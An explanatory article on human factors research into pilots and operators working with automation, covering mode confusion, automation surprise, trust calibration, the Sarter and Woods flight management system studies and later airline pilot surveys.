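# How experts work with intelligent machines: the research methods of human factors and what they have found

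## Studying skilled people who work with automation

Human factors is the study of how people use machines, tools and procedures at work, and of how to design these so that people can use them well. One branch studies skilled workers, such as pilots, weather forecasters and radiologists, who share a task with an automated system that acts or advises alongside them. Researchers call one or more such workers and their system a human-automation team, and study the team as a single unit. They mostly want to know whether people can tell what the machine is doing, and whether people rely on it about as much as its performance justifies.

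### Origins in the cockpit

The field developed through work on aircraft. In July 1945 the psychologists Walter Grether and Paul Fitts arrived at Wright Field in Ohio to form a psychology branch in a military medical laboratory, according to The Mobility Forum's *How Psychologists Helped Make Today’s Planes Safer* (2022). Late that year Fitts and his colleague Richard Jones began collecting pilots' accounts of mistakes in the cockpit.

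For *Psychological Aspects of Instrument Display* (1947), Fitts and Jones asked pilots to describe in detail an error they had made, or seen someone else make, in reading an instrument or understanding a signal. They interviewed fifty pilots individually with a wire recorder running, interviewed fifty more in small groups, and got back 524 printed forms, of which only 187 described an error of this kind. They analysed 270 accounts, which fell into nine categories. The most common mistake was misreading the altimeter by exactly 1,000 feet, which 36 pilots described. Altimeters then had three pointers on one dial, and most of the pilots who misread them thought they were higher than they were. First pilots made 125 of the 270 errors and cadets made 48, so the errors were not limited to beginners.

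Fitts and Jones concluded that better instruments could prevent most such errors. They had assumed from the start that many "pilot errors" were really faults of design, and a collection of remembered mistakes cannot properly test that assumption because it doesn't show how often pilots read the same dial correctly. Still, when dozens of pilots report the same mistake on the same dial, carelessness is a poor explanation. A companion study covered 460 errors in using controls. *Show Pilot Error Causes Most Air Crashes*, a newspaper article that seems to describe that study, reports that half of the errors involved operating the wrong control, such as the wing flaps instead of the landing gear.

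John Flanagan, a psychologist who had worked on the selection of American aircrew during the war, turned this kind of collecting into a general method. In *The critical incident technique* (1954), he described how to gather accounts of specific occasions when someone's action plainly helped or harmed the work, and how to sort them into categories. The technique lets researchers study events they would almost never witness, but it depends on memory and candour, favours recent events and leaves out routine work. Later researchers built on it to develop the critical decision method, an interview that goes over one difficult incident several times.

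### From acting to supervising

The pilots whom Fitts and Jones interviewed flew mostly by hand. As automation spread through cockpits, power stations and chemical plants, more of people's work there became supervisory control, in which a person sets goals for an automated system, monitors it and steps in when needed.

Sheridan (1984), in *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control*, described supervisory control as two loops. In the inner loop, a computer reads the sensors and adjusts the controls. In the outer loop, a person instructs the computer and watches the results. Sheridan listed the person's tasks as planning, giving commands, monitoring their execution, discovering when the machine has failed or finished, intervening in emergencies, and learning from experience. A pilot flying by hand works in the inner loop all the time, whereas a supervisor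 may go hours without touching anything, and most of the job is then monitoring.

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a five-page paper that the field still treats as a starting point, the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation can make an operator's work harder. A designer who considers the operator unreliable will try to automate the operator's job, she observed, but can automate only the parts that the designer knows how to specify. The operator keeps the rest, which usually means watching the automatic system and taking control when it cannot cope. These are the hardest moments of the old job, and the operator now faces them without the practice that the easy ones used to provide.

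Bainbridge described what operators lose when they stop controlling a process themselves. An experienced process operator moves a plant to a new setting with a few well-timed actions, while a novice overshoots and corrects, making the output swing around the target. This timing fades with disuse, so a former expert who takes over after months of monitoring may make the plant swing too. The operator will then struggle to tell whether the readings show a fault in the plant or the effects of their own clumsy corrections. Knowledge also fades, because people easily recall only what they use often. And an operator who has not been controlling the process lacks a current picture of it. Bainbridge noted that manual operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An operator who must take over in seconds has no time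 to do this. Since take-over tends to come when something has already gone wrong, it requires more than average skill from an operator whose skill has declined.

Bainbridge cited laboratory research on vigilance to argue that even highly motivated people monitoring a system cannot keep their visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Alarms can alert operators to problems, but then somebody has to notice when the alarms fail. Operators can be made to write down readings so that they pay attention, but people can copy numbers without taking them in. An automatic controller can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the fault becomes too large. And if a company installed a computer because it makes decisions better and faster than a person, the operator cannot check those decisions as they are made.

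"Ironies of Automation" bases its argument on other people's studies, most of them from process plants, and contains no new measurements. It is hard to dispute that skills fade and attention flags, but Bainbridge left open how fast this happens and in which jobs it matters. She suspected that the automated plants of 1983 relied on the skills of operators who had learned the work by hand, and that their successors would not have those skills. She recommended a period of manual control in every shift or, failing that, practice in a simulator. She thought the most reliable systems might need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least experience of trouble.

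### Modes

A supervisor has to keep track of the machine's mode, which determines how the machine behaves and what a given command does. An autopilot has many modes, including one that holds vertical speed, in which adding engine power makes the aircraft fly faster. In a mode that holds airspeed by raising or lowering the nose, adding power changes the vertical speed instead, according to the flight-training site Boldmethod.

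Suppose a pilot sets the autopilot to descend at 500 feet per minute and leaves the engines at low power. The autopilot has to keep the nose up to make the descent that shallow, so the aircraft slows. Near the lowest safe airspeed, the autopilot switches to a mode that protects speed. The nose drops and the aircraft descends faster than 500 feet per minute without a command from anyone. Cirrus describes similar logic in a manual for its SR22 light aircraft, whose autopilot holds the selected vertical speed only until the airspeed falls to a set minimum.

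Mode awareness is knowing which mode the machine is in and what it will do next. A pilot who has it expects the switch when the airspeed falls. Mode confusion is a mistaken belief about which mode the machine is in or how it will behave. A pilot who thinks that the 500 feet per minute still applies has this kind of confusion. An automation surprise occurs when the machine does something its operator did not expect, as when that pilot notices the steeper descent. Mode confusion does not always lead to surprise, because it can go unnoticed, and a faulty sensor can surprise a pilot who was never confused about the mode.

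Psychologists first studied mode errors with word processors and similar devices, which changed state only when the user did something. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, argued that automated cockpits no longer fit this description. The flight management system, the computer that can fly an airliner along a programmed route, offered pilots at least five ways of changing altitude. It could also change mode by itself, on reaching a target or to keep the aircraft out of an unsafe condition, so a pilot, unlike someone using a word processor, could make a mode error by doing nothing.

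Sarter and Woods illustrated the danger with the crash of an airliner at Bangalore in 1990. During the approach, the pilot selected a lower altitude. Because the aircraft was within 200 feet of the altitude he had entered before, this also put the automation into "open descent", a mode in which the engines idle and the nose angle alone controls the speed. Without power, the aircraft could hold its speed only by descending very steeply. The crew discovered what had happened only ten seconds before impact, too late to recover with the engines at idle. Nobody could ask the pilot whether he knew he was inside the 200-foot band, so the claim that he did not is an inference from his actions, though a plausible one.

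### Trust and reliance

A pilot who knows what the autopilot is doing must still decide whether to depend on it. Trust is a person's attitude that a machine will help them reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain. Reliance is the act of using the machine, following it or leaving it unchecked. Researchers commonly measure trust by asking people to rate it, and reliance by observing what people do.

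How much people rely on automation doesn't always match how much they trust it. Bainbridge knew of a plant where managers had to be present during the night shift, because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual. The operators' reliance on the automation when a manager was there is poor evidence that they trusted it, and their switching to manual is only slightly better evidence that they didn't. Bainbridge took the story to be about how much people value their own skill.

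Calibration is the match between a person's trust in a machine and how well the machine performs. A person is poorly calibrated if they believe everything said by an adviser that is right 60 percent of the time, or ignore one that is right 99 percent of the time. Complacency means monitoring a machine less than its reliability warrants. To call someone complacent, a researcher needs an independent standard of how often a good monitor would have checked, because a person who rarely checks a system that fails once in ten years may be dividing their attention sensibly and will probably still miss the failure. Automation bias is following a machine's wrong advice, or missing a problem because the machine did not report it, as when a radiologist misses a tumour that the software did not mark.

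### Person and machine as one system

Erik Hollnagel and David Woods proposed in 1983 that designers should think of person and machine as a single "joint cognitive system" that uses knowledge to plan and adjust its actions toward a goal. On this view, designers should judge their work by how well the pair performs, and improving the machine does not guarantee that the pair will perform better.

Woods (1985), in *Cognitive Technologies*, considered a hypothetical computer consultant, a program that takes in data and puts out a diagnosis or some other solution. Its designers judge it by how often it is right. The user types in the data, reads the answer, and accepts or rejects it. Woods objected that the user remains responsible for the outcome but has little practical say in it. Some users will find grounds to reject every answer, while others will accept every answer, whether or not they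 trust the computer, because the consequences of wrongly overriding it could be too serious for them. He also quoted a complaint about software that lays out integrated circuits. The program does the whole job except for five wires, and to connect them the engineer must rethink the problem from the beginning, with no idea why the program put things where it did.

Woods concluded that a machine and a person who checks its answers may do worse together than the machine alone. In a hypothetical set of 100 cases, the machine gets 90 right. The person rejects and corrects 4 of the 10 wrong answers, but also replaces 9 of the 90 right answers with wrong ones, so the pair gets 85 right. The person is four times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one, but that ratio would have to exceed nine for the pair to do better than this machine alone, and 99 if the machine were right 99 percent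 of the time.

The consultant was imaginary, and Woods admitted that very little was known about how well people filter another decision maker's solutions. His support came largely from mathematical models of a person judging the output of an automatic detector. In these models, whether the pair did better or worse than the detector alone depended on the detector's alarm threshold and on the person's workload and way of monitoring. There was some experimental evidence that a computer aid can do harm. Bainbridge cited a 1980 study in which operators performed worse with computer help, because they still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work.

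### Why experts are hard to study, and how researchers do it

Questions like these call for evidence about people who know the job, but they are hard to study. Much of their knowledge is unspoken, so an operator can time a correction perfectly and be unable to say how. Serious failures are rare, and a researcher could sit in a control room for a year without seeing one. Sarter and Woods pointed out that well-engineered automation handles routine situations and causes trouble mainly in complicated ones, which any single practitioner seldom meets. Experts are also few, and their employers need them at work. Students are easier to find, but they lack the knowledge and habits of the trade and may behave differently with the same machine. Woods would accept engineering graduate students in place of experts if they first had extensive practice on a highly realistic task.

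The choice of method is largely a choice between control and realism, since more of one usually means less of the other. In a controlled study, the researcher decides what happens and keeps everything else the same, so a difference in behaviour has one likely cause. In a realistic study, people do their real job, with their own tools and something at stake.

Observation, in which the researcher sits with people at work, is highly realistic, but the researcher cannot control what happens. Interviews can cover rare events and the reasoning behind a decision, but they depend on memory. Recordings from cameras, eye trackers or computer logs show what people did without relying on their memory, though often not why they did it.

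Accident investigators study failures in which the danger was real, working backwards from a known outcome in which many things went wrong together. On 24 September 1994 an Airbus A310 approaching Paris Orly in good weather suddenly climbed with its nose high and stalled before the crew regained control, according to *Incident to the Airbus A310 registered YR-LCA operated by Tarom on 24/09/1994*, a summary by the French accident investigators, BEA. The official findings, quoted in Aviation Safety Network's *Loss of control Accident Airbus A310-325 YR-LCA, Saturday 24 September 1994*, include a change of mode that the crew did not understand, a rushed approach, poor teamwork and flaps set too hastily. One case cannot show how much each of these mattered.

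In a controlled experiment, the researcher puts people in different conditions, such as with and without a computer's advice, and compares the results. In a simulation, experts do something close to their real work while the researcher introduces a problem. For *Experimental Study of Vertical Flight Path Mode Awareness*, Johnson and Pritchett (1995), at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had twelve airline pilots fly simulated landing approaches using a mode that holds the angle of descent. During one approach, the experimenter secretly triggered the vertical-speed mode, and the aircraft began to sink quickly below its intended path. Ten of the twelve pilots did not detect the high descent rate before the aircraft had strayed significantly from that path. Sarter and Woods had already described how easily pilots can confuse these modes in one airliner, where they enter both targets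 through the same display and an angle of 2.5 degrees looks almost the same as 2,500 feet per minute.

Observing ordinary flights would not have produced twelve pilots facing the same wrong mode. But because the experimenter introduced the error, the study could test whether pilots notice a wrong mode but could not measure how often they select one. With only twelve pilots, the true rate of missing the wrong mode could plausibly be anywhere from about half to nearly all. To address such limits, Woods used several methods on the same problem. He and Nadine Sarter studied the flight management system this way, gathering pilots' stories of surprises and watching pilots in training before designing a simulator test.

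## Airline pilots and the flight management computer

Sarter and Woods built their studies of the flight management system on a finding by Earl Wiener, who in 1986 and 1987 had asked volunteer Boeing 757 pilots how far they agreed with statements about the aircraft's automation. About 55 percent of those with more than a year on the 757 agreed that the automation still did things that surprised them, and about 20 percent agreed that it had modes and features they did not understand. A designer or an instructor would need to know what surprised the pilots and when, but ratings like these do not include that information.

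To find out, Sarter and Woods worked with pilots of another Boeing, the 737-300, in the three studies mentioned earlier: a survey, an observation of training and a simulator test.

### Two places to give instructions

Pilots of the 737-300 can instruct the flight management system through two devices. The control display unit has a keyboard and a small screen, and pilots use it to type in a route with its altitudes and speeds. The data fill many pages, and the screen shows only one at a time. The mode control panel has knobs for setting single targets, such as a heading or an altitude, and buttons for choosing modes.

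Two modes follow the plan the pilots have typed in. Lateral navigation steers along the route, and vertical navigation, known as VNAV, flies the planned climbs and descents. Simpler modes follow targets the pilot dials into the panel. Short codes called mode annunciations show on the main flight display which modes are active.

The two sets of instructions can conflict. VNAV will not take the aircraft below the altitude set on the panel, so if a pilot programs a descent but forgets to dial in a lower altitude, the aircraft will fly level past the point where it should have started down. Sarter and Woods found that pilots treated the panel and the keyboard as separate systems, though an engineer would see them as parts of one, and switched to the panel when the keyboard became too much trouble.

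### What 135 pilots reported

Sarter and Woods sent a questionnaire to 887 pilots who flew the 737-300 for one airline, and 135 replied. The respondents had flown the aircraft for an average of 944 hours. They rated Wiener's two statements, adapted to the 737, and then described as many real surprises as they could remember, along with any modes they did not understand.

Two thirds agreed that the automation still surprised them, and 45 percent agreed that they did not understand all of it. Previous experience with a "glass cockpit", in which computer screens replace most of the dials, seemed to matter a good deal. Of the pilots without it, 54 percent admitted to gaps in their understanding, compared with 11 percent of those who had it, though the second group had only 19 pilots.

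The descriptions were more useful than the ratings. The largest group of problems concerned vertical navigation (VNAV), and 38 reports were about how VNAV calculates and flies its path. In 25 of these, pilots said they could not picture the path the computer had calculated, so they could not tell why the aircraft was behaving as it was.

One crew had planned to cruise at 31,000 feet, but air traffic control held them at 29,000, and the crew did not correct the cruise altitude in the computer. At the point where the descent should have begun, the aircraft stayed level and slowed from 280 knots to 190 while the crew worked out what was wrong. They then started the descent themselves. The aircraft was now well above the computer's planned path, and the computer made it dive at 6,000 feet per minute to get back. The dive set off an alert at air traffic control and took the aircraft to its maximum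 speed, although every part of the automation had worked as its designers intended.

Another 54 reports concerned rejected data entries. The airline had three slightly different versions of the software in service at the time, and pilots had to type the same altitude restriction differently in each. If they used the wrong format, the computer displayed "Invalid Entry" without indicating the correct one. A survey at another airline, or a year later, might have produced far fewer such complaints.

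In 28 reports, the machine had changed mode without a command. Usually it had switched out of vertical-speed mode because the airspeed had deviated too far, as in the earlier example of a shallow descent at low power. Smaller groups of reports concerned rarely used features, abrupt guidance, targets hidden on other pages and the effects of partial failures.

These are counts of reports, and they do not show how often each problem occurred. One pilot could supply several reports, and Sarter and Woods left out any surprise that only one pilot mentioned. Only 15 percent of the pilots replied, and those with a good story may well have been more likely to reply. But the survey was meant to gather a varied collection of difficulties, and it did not have to be representative to do that.

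### Watching crews learn

In the survey, pilots could describe only the surprises they had noticed and remembered, so for the second study one of the researchers sat in on fifteen training sessions with ten crews who were moving to the 737-300 from other aircraft. Each three-hour session took place in a fixed-base trainer, which has a working cockpit but does not move. The researcher noted how the crews used the flight management system and where they went wrong.

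She also listened to their conversations with the instructor, who sometimes stopped the flight to ask questions. Questions and explanations are a normal part of training, so she could hear the pilots' reasoning without the artificial step of asking them to talk aloud for a researcher.

In the early sessions, the pilots had trouble with basics, such as typing data in the right format or finding the right page. Sarter and Woods report that these difficulties soon faded. The problems that remained in the last sessions were those that experienced pilots had described in the survey, including uncommanded mode changes, the logic of VNAV, and how to get out of a mode. The crews had learned recipes that worked but often could not explain why.

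Some pilots did have the knowledge but could not use it, a problem psychologists call inert knowledge. For example, a pilot might correctly describe what the autothrottle, which moves the engine power levers, does during take-off but be unable to answer when asked about an aborted take-off.

The observer also noticed a social difficulty in the six of ten crews where only one pilot had flown a glass cockpit before. The experienced pilot often had to wait for the other to catch up, and the newcomer sometimes kept quiet to avoid slowing things down. Researchers would probably have missed this if they had used only a questionnaire about the machine.

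### From incidents to probes

By now Sarter and Woods knew what kinds of trouble pilots had, but not how many experienced pilots would have the same trouble in the same situation. To find out, they needed scenario probes, which are events or questions planted in a simulation to bring out a particular kind of knowledge or error.

The researchers first chose the setting, a part-task simulator that the airline used to teach the flight management system. A part-task simulator reproduces only some of the equipment and tasks of a job. A laboratory task would have lacked the competing demands of a real flight. A full-mission simulator, which reproduces the whole job, would have been expensive and would have added motion and an outside view that the study did not need.

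Then, with a flight instructor, they looked for a moment in an ordinary flight when each kind of difficulty would arise. One crew in the survey had been unable to get out of approach mode, in which the aircraft follows radio beams down to the runway. When air traffic control suddenly told them to stay level and turn left, they pressed the buttons for holding altitude and selecting a heading. Neither had any effect, and they finally switched off all the automation. To test for this difficulty in the simulator, the researchers waited until the aircraft had just locked on to the beams, then asked the pilot how to leave the mode if the controller ordered a change of heading and altitude.

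The table shows how other difficulties from the survey reappeared in the simulated flight.

| Difficulty in the survey | Reports | Probe in the simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding how VNAV works out its path | 38 | After the flight, the pilot explains how two types of VNAV descent control speed and where each one ends |
| Mode changes nobody commanded | 28 | During a climb, the pilot says what will happen in vertical-speed mode if the climb is too steep |
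| Knowing which target is active | 10 | The instructor sets a pointer to the wrong thrust value, and the pilot says which value the autothrottle will follow |
| Choosing among several methods | 10 | The pilot carries out a task, then names other ways of doing it |
| Data that do not carry over to other pages | 9 | The pilot enters a new cruise speed and says whether it will also apply to the descent |
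| Effects of partial failures | 3 | The radio beam that guides the descent fails on the final approach |

The probes had to fit into one plausible flight, from Los Angeles to San Francisco. The flight took about 60 minutes because the researchers sped up the simulated aircraft during quiet stretches. Twenty pilots flew it, one at a time. Fourteen had airline experience in glass cockpits, averaging about 1,000 hours, and six were finishing their training on the 737-300. The instructor played both the second pilot and air traffic control. An observer sat behind them, triggered the failures, and recorded the pilot's actions on a sheet preprinted with the likely courses of action. The questions came when workload was low, and the simulation kept running while the pilot answered.

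The researchers also included ordinary tasks so they could tell whether a pilot who failed a probe was simply bad at using the system.

### What the 20 pilots could and could not do

Fewer than six of the 20 pilots had any difficulty using the flight management computer to change a route, set up a holding pattern, prepare an instrument approach or enter altitude restrictions. But more than 14 showed gaps on each of seven other probes, including aborting a take-off, leaving approach mode and predicting which mode annunciations would appear.

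The aborted take-off best shows how a pilot can operate a system every day without understanding it. On a normal take-off in the 737-300, the pilot pushes the power levers partway forward and presses a button, and the autothrottle then drives the levers to take-off power. Below 64 knots, if the pilot pulls the levers back, the autothrottle pushes them forward again. At 64 knots it changes to a mode called throttle hold and stops driving the levers, which then stay wherever the pilot puts them.

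The right way to stop during take-off depends on the plane's speed. Above 64 knots, a pilot can pull back the levers, reverse the engines' thrust and brake. At 40 knots, the pilot must also disconnect the autothrottle, or the engines may return to take-off power while the pilot is trying to stop.

Just before take-off, the researchers asked each pilot how they would abort the take-off at 40 knots, and stressed the speed. Sixteen of the 20 described pulling back the thrust levers, reversing thrust and braking, but did not mention disconnecting the autothrottle. The researchers then asked them directly whether they would disconnect it. Three realised that they had forgotten a step. Two weren't sure, and said they would hold the levers back by hand in case they moved. Sarter and Woods doubted that these two would do so in a real emergency, since a pilot who does not expect the levers to move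 has no reason to hold them.

Only four of the 20 pilots disconnected the autothrottle without a reminder. One of them did so because he believed it was standard procedure and didn't know what it prevented, so only three did it for the right reason. By the researchers' count, 13 pilots did not understand how the autothrottle worked during take-off, and three understood it but failed to use what they knew.

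The pilots in the study answered a question about aborting a take-off but did not abort one. In a real aborted take-off, a pilot would feel the levers push forward and might react in time, but would also have less time to think and no questions to help them.

The approach-mode probe gave a similar result. Only three pilots knew all three ways out of the mode, and seven could name none. Fourteen suggested at least one method that would not have worked, most often pressing the approach button a second time. If the controller's instruction was meant to prevent a collision, a pilot would have no time to try methods until one worked.

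When the descent beam failed at about 3,000 feet, the only sign was that some markings vanished from the display in front of the pilots. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, even though they were looking straight at the display. People are poor at noticing that something has gone, and Sarter and Woods concluded that designers should not use a disappearing symbol as a warning.

For this probe, they report that 54 percent of pilots correctly explained the consequences of the failure and that only 15 percent knew how those consequences would differ at a lower altitude. No whole number of pilots out of 20 gives 54 percent, but both percentages fit a group of 13, so some pilots apparently did not face this part of the test. The threshold of "more than 14" is also rather strict in places. A pilot had to know about both kinds of VNAV descent to count as having no gap, although 12 of the 20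 knew where one of the two kinds ends.

### What experience changed

Airline experience helped with some things. Five of the six trainees entered a new target and then forgot to engage a mode that would act on it, nine times in all. Only two of the 14 experienced pilots made this mistake, once each. The buttons for lateral and vertical navigation are on the panel, away from the keyboard on which pilots enter the targets for them, which may be why people forgot them. A human co-pilot who heard a new altitude would assume that the captain wanted to go there. Sarter and Woods thought the pilots expected the same of the computer.

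Experience also taught pilots what to avoid. Early in the flight, the researchers asked them to join a course leading away from a radio beacon. Of the experienced pilots, 93 percent used a quick method from the panel. Most of the trainees used the keyboard, but none of the trainees realised that this method required them to create a waypoint for the aircraft to fly to. Half of the experienced pilots also had difficulty when they tried the task with lateral navigation. Much of the pilots' competence on ordinary tasks came from sticking to a few familiar methods, so the gaps in their knowledge were hard to see as long as they could choose their method.

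Sarter and Woods's figures do not support their broader conclusion that new pilots tend to use the highest level of automation in every situation. All six trainees used the simpler panel mode for a low climb, and five used it for an unplanned descent from 29,000 feet, for which most of the experienced pilots preferred VNAV. With only six trainees, it is hard to conclude more than that the two groups chose differently.

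The pilots, especially those with long experience, did worse in the simulator than the earlier surveys had suggested. After the flight, one pilot remarked, "I never knew that I did not know this," and several others made similar comments. Pilots will not report gaps in their knowledge on a questionnaire if they are unaware of them, which is a reason to treat all later surveys of mode confusion as incomplete.

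### How far the results reach

The 20 pilots in the simulator all flew one type of aircraft. They were volunteers who received a small payment. Some had answered a notice, and the airline's training department had approached others. Pilots who were nervous about their knowledge may have stayed away, in which case pilots in general would do worse than these 20 did. Even if the 20 had been a random sample, the share of all such pilots who would leave out the autothrottle could be anywhere from about 56 to 94 percent.

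The questions Sarter and Woods asked during the flight gave pilots hints about what was important. A pilot who hears "how would you abort at 40 knots?" learns that 40 knots matters. Sarter and Woods themselves criticised a rival technique, in which researchers freeze a simulation and quiz the pilot, for the same flaw. The hints should have made the questions easier, so they do not explain the pilots' failures, but they do mean that the study partly tested knowledge and only partly tested whether pilots keep track of modes while flying.

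The researchers did not record video, because pilots and their unions would not have agreed to it. They argued that an observer who knows what to look for is better than hours of tape, and for most of the probes this is probably right. But without video, nobody could check the observer's notes, and the researchers could not say exactly how long each pilot took to notice the failed beam.

The study also doesn't show how much of the trouble came from poor displays and how much from poor training. Sarter and Woods blamed both and thought each made the other worse, since a pilot who cannot see what the automation is doing cannot learn from experience how it works. To separate the two, researchers would have to compare similar pilots given different displays or different training. The failure rates don't describe ordinary flying either, because the researchers picked situations they already knew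 to be troublesome.

### The Airbus A320

The 737-300 had an early glass cockpit, and later designs might have dealt with these problems. The same two researchers next tested pilots of the Airbus A320, a more heavily automated aircraft, this time in a full-mission simulator.

On older equipment, a typical mode error was to give a command that meant something different in the current mode. Mode errors and surprises still occurred on the A320, but the pilot's mistake was more often to intervene too late or not at all while the automation did something undesirable. The researchers suggested that this may have been because the automation did more on its own and its parts were more closely linked, so that one change could set off others.

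An error is harder to catch when the automation starts the change, because the pilot may be busy with something else. A pilot who presses a button is paying attention to the automation at that moment and may notice an unexpected response.

### Searching for the gap by computer

A simulator can test only the situations that somebody has thought of. In the late 1990s the computer scientist John Rushby and his colleagues developed a way to search for situations that nobody had thought of. Albano, Fregnani and de Andrade (2022), in *Analysis of Automation Mode Confusion with Brazilian Airline Pilots*, summarise the psychology behind this method. Operators use a mental model of how a system behaves to decide what to do, so they are surprised when the system departs from that model.

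Rushby described the pilot's mental model as precisely as the machine. The analyst writes down the autopilot as a set of states, with rules for which event moves it from one state to another, and then does the same for what the pilot believes, which usually gives fewer states and simpler rules. A program called a model checker feeds the same events to both descriptions and checks every combination of states they can reach. If the pilot's model predicts the machine's behavior wrongly in one of these combinations, the program prints the sequence of events that led there.

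His example was a climb in an MD-88 airliner. The pilot selects an altitude of 5,000 feet and a rate of climb. This arms the autopilot to level off at 5,000, and the pilot believes it will stay armed until the aircraft gets there.

| Event | What the autopilot does | What the pilot believes |
|---|---|---|
| The pilot selects 5,000 feet and begins to climb | Climbs, with the level-off armed | The same |
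| The aircraft gets close to 5,000 feet | Enters a capture mode to level off, and the level-off is no longer armed because it has begun | Still climbing, with the level-off armed |
| The pilot adjusts the rate of climb | Leaves capture mode and climbs at the new rate, with nothing armed | Climbing at the new rate, with the level-off armed |
| The aircraft reaches 5,000 feet | Keeps climbing | The aircraft will level off |

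The two models begin to differ at the second step. The difference is harmless at first because the aircraft is about to level off anyway, but it becomes dangerous when the pilot makes a small adjustment that would have been safe a few seconds earlier. An ordinary test flight could easily miss this problem, which appears only if the pilot turns the wheel during a short interval. The model checker tries every order of events, so it will find the problem if both descriptions are accurate.

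The method's weak point is the accuracy of the mental model. Engineers can take the autopilot's rules from its software, but they have no specification for how a pilot understands it. If the analyst makes the mental model too simple, the program will report confusions that no real pilot would have, and if the model is too complete, the program will find nothing. The method also does not show how often a bad sequence occurs in practice.

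Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe, in *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, provide some evidence about what real pilots believe. They gave airline pilots written descriptions of five surprises in which the automation was working properly, and asked for explanations. One scenario closely resembled Rushby's case. An aircraft is climbing and has just begun to capture its altitude when the controller assigns a lower one. The pilot sets the new altitude, but the aircraft keeps climbing without levelling off. Of the 89 pilots who received this scenario, 44 gave only acceptable explanations and 37 gave no acceptable ones.

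Computer scientists were therefore right that some pilots don't understand altitude capture. But about half of the pilots understood it well enough, so a single mental model cannot represent them all.

The pilots did best at explaining why an aircraft overshot a turn toward the runway, which can also happen to someone flying by hand, and 83 percent gave consistently acceptable answers. They did worst on a descent under VNAV that failed to meet its altitude restrictions, where only 21 percent did so. In that descent, the computer's actions depend on calculations the pilot cannot see. Neither flying hours nor experience with automation predicted who would do well, so years of using the system had apparently not taught pilots how it worked. However, the pilots were explaining events on paper, some of which might not apply to the aircraft they flew, and a pilot who writes a poor explanation may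 still handle the situation correctly.

### How often it happens now

In 2006 the US government and the airline industry set up a joint working group to examine how well airlines had dealt with such weaknesses. Rosenkrans (2008), in *Autoflight Audit*, reported that the group expected to finish in 2009. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, published the group's report on flight path management in 2013. Albano and colleagues list among its conclusions that pilots sometimes relied too much on automation and were reluctant to intervene, and that they still made mode confusion errors.

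According to Avi-Go's news summary *Automation Surprise*, the report found that automation-related surprise played a part in 23 percent of the accidents reviewed and 45 percent of the incidents, and that wrong mode selection played a part in 27 percent of the accidents. These percentages cover only events that went badly enough for someone to investigate, so they don't measure the risk on a flight. They leave out flights on which a crew was briefly confused without consequence.

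In *Automation surprise*, De Boer and Hurts (2017) surveyed 200 Dutch airline pilots and estimated that each had about three automation surprises a year. The pilots typically flew 28 flights a month, so this is roughly one surprise per hundred flights. Fewer than one in ten of the surprises they reviewed had put the aircraft into an undesired state, and they estimated that a pilot had one serious enough to report only once every one to three years. Less experienced pilots reported more surprises, as did those who worked duty periods of over eight hours.

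To jog the pilots' memories, the researchers asked when the pilots had last exclaimed something like "What is it doing now?" Wiener had called this one of the three most common questions in glass cockpits, along with why it did that and what it will do next. The question is a good prompt, but pilots exclaim only after noticing something odd, so the count omits cases that nobody noticed.

De Boer and Dekker (2017), in *Models of Automation Surprise*, used the same survey to compare two explanations of why automation surprises pilots. The first is that pilots trust the automation too much and stop monitoring it. The second is that they are trying to make sense of a complicated system and are surprised when the evidence no longer fits their understanding. De Boer and Dekker favoured the second, partly because 89 percent of the pilots had discovered the surprise themselves instead of learning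 of it from a colleague or an alarm. But they had asked pilots to recall moments of their own astonishment, so a high figure was almost guaranteed.

De Boer and Dekker also argued that pilots rarely blamed too much trust in the automation. Pilots ticked this cause in 38 cases, reported as 12 percent, which is a share of all 315 causes ticked. As a share of the 180 surprises, it is 21 percent, about the same as the 19 percent reported for lack of knowledge about the aircraft's systems, which also appears to be a share of surprises. The most common answer by far was a malfunction, at 63 percent. Since aircraft systems seldom fail, De Boer and Dekker took this to mean that the pilots had misunderstood a system that was working correctly. Their interpretation may be right, but the pilots themselves reported a malfunction.

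Their better evidence is about pilots' trust after a surprise. Of the 180 pilots who described one, 106 said it had not changed their trust in the automation, and only 17 rated their loss of trust in the upper half of the scale. Pilots seem to regard surprises as part of the job.

Albano and colleagues adapted the Dutch questionnaire for Brazil and received 145 replies in June 2021. Avi-Go credits this survey to a researcher named Joris Field. The survey asked specifically about mode confusion, and pilots reported an average of 2.01 ± 0.40 episodes per year. A third of the pilots reported none in the past year, and about half reported one to three.

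The average of 2.01 is less precise than it looks, because pilots chose from ranges such as "1 to 3" and the figure comes from taking the middle of each range. Two pilots account for about a ninth of all the episodes, and one of them said both that confusion was rare and that it had happened more than 20 times that year. The researchers recruited partly through the association of pilots at Gol, an airline that flies the Boeing 737, and 81 percent of the respondents flew that aircraft. The survey therefore provides very little evidence about whether Boeing or Airbus pilots are confused more often.

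The same bias makes this survey a fairly good follow-up to the one by Sarter and Woods, since it covers later versions of the same aircraft some thirty years on. Vertical navigation (VNAV) was still the main problem. Nine in ten pilots named the vertical path and speed as the most confusing part of the automation, and three VNAV modes made up 61 percent of the answers about where confusion had occurred. One reason is that VNAV can switch from holding the path to holding the speed when the wind differs from the forecast, which takes the aircraft off the planned descent. Pilots placed most of the trouble in the descent, the approach and the go-around, when they have the least time to sort it out. Most said the last episode had not affected the flight, but forty had had to correct the vertical path, and twelve had ended up with an unstable approach or a go-around.

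The two surveys agree that the typical airline pilot meets an automation surprise a few times a year and nearly always recovers. The much worse results in the simulator are compatible with this, because situations such as an abort at 40 knots hardly ever arise, and a pilot can go through a career without discovering that the levers would have moved. In *Evaluation of Fixed-Wing Pilot Strategies in Startle and Surprise Events*, a survey of 92 civilian and military pilots, automation surprises were among the events that caused the highest workload, along with system malfunctions and severe turbulence.

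Crews still make the same errors with modes and VNAV as in the past, according to the trade publication AIN (2024), which drew on a NASA newsletter of pilots' incident reports. AIN added that these errors matter more now because airspace in the United States relies increasingly on routes and approaches that aircraft fly by computer. Pilots file these reports voluntarily, so the reports show that the errors persist but not whether they have become more or less common.

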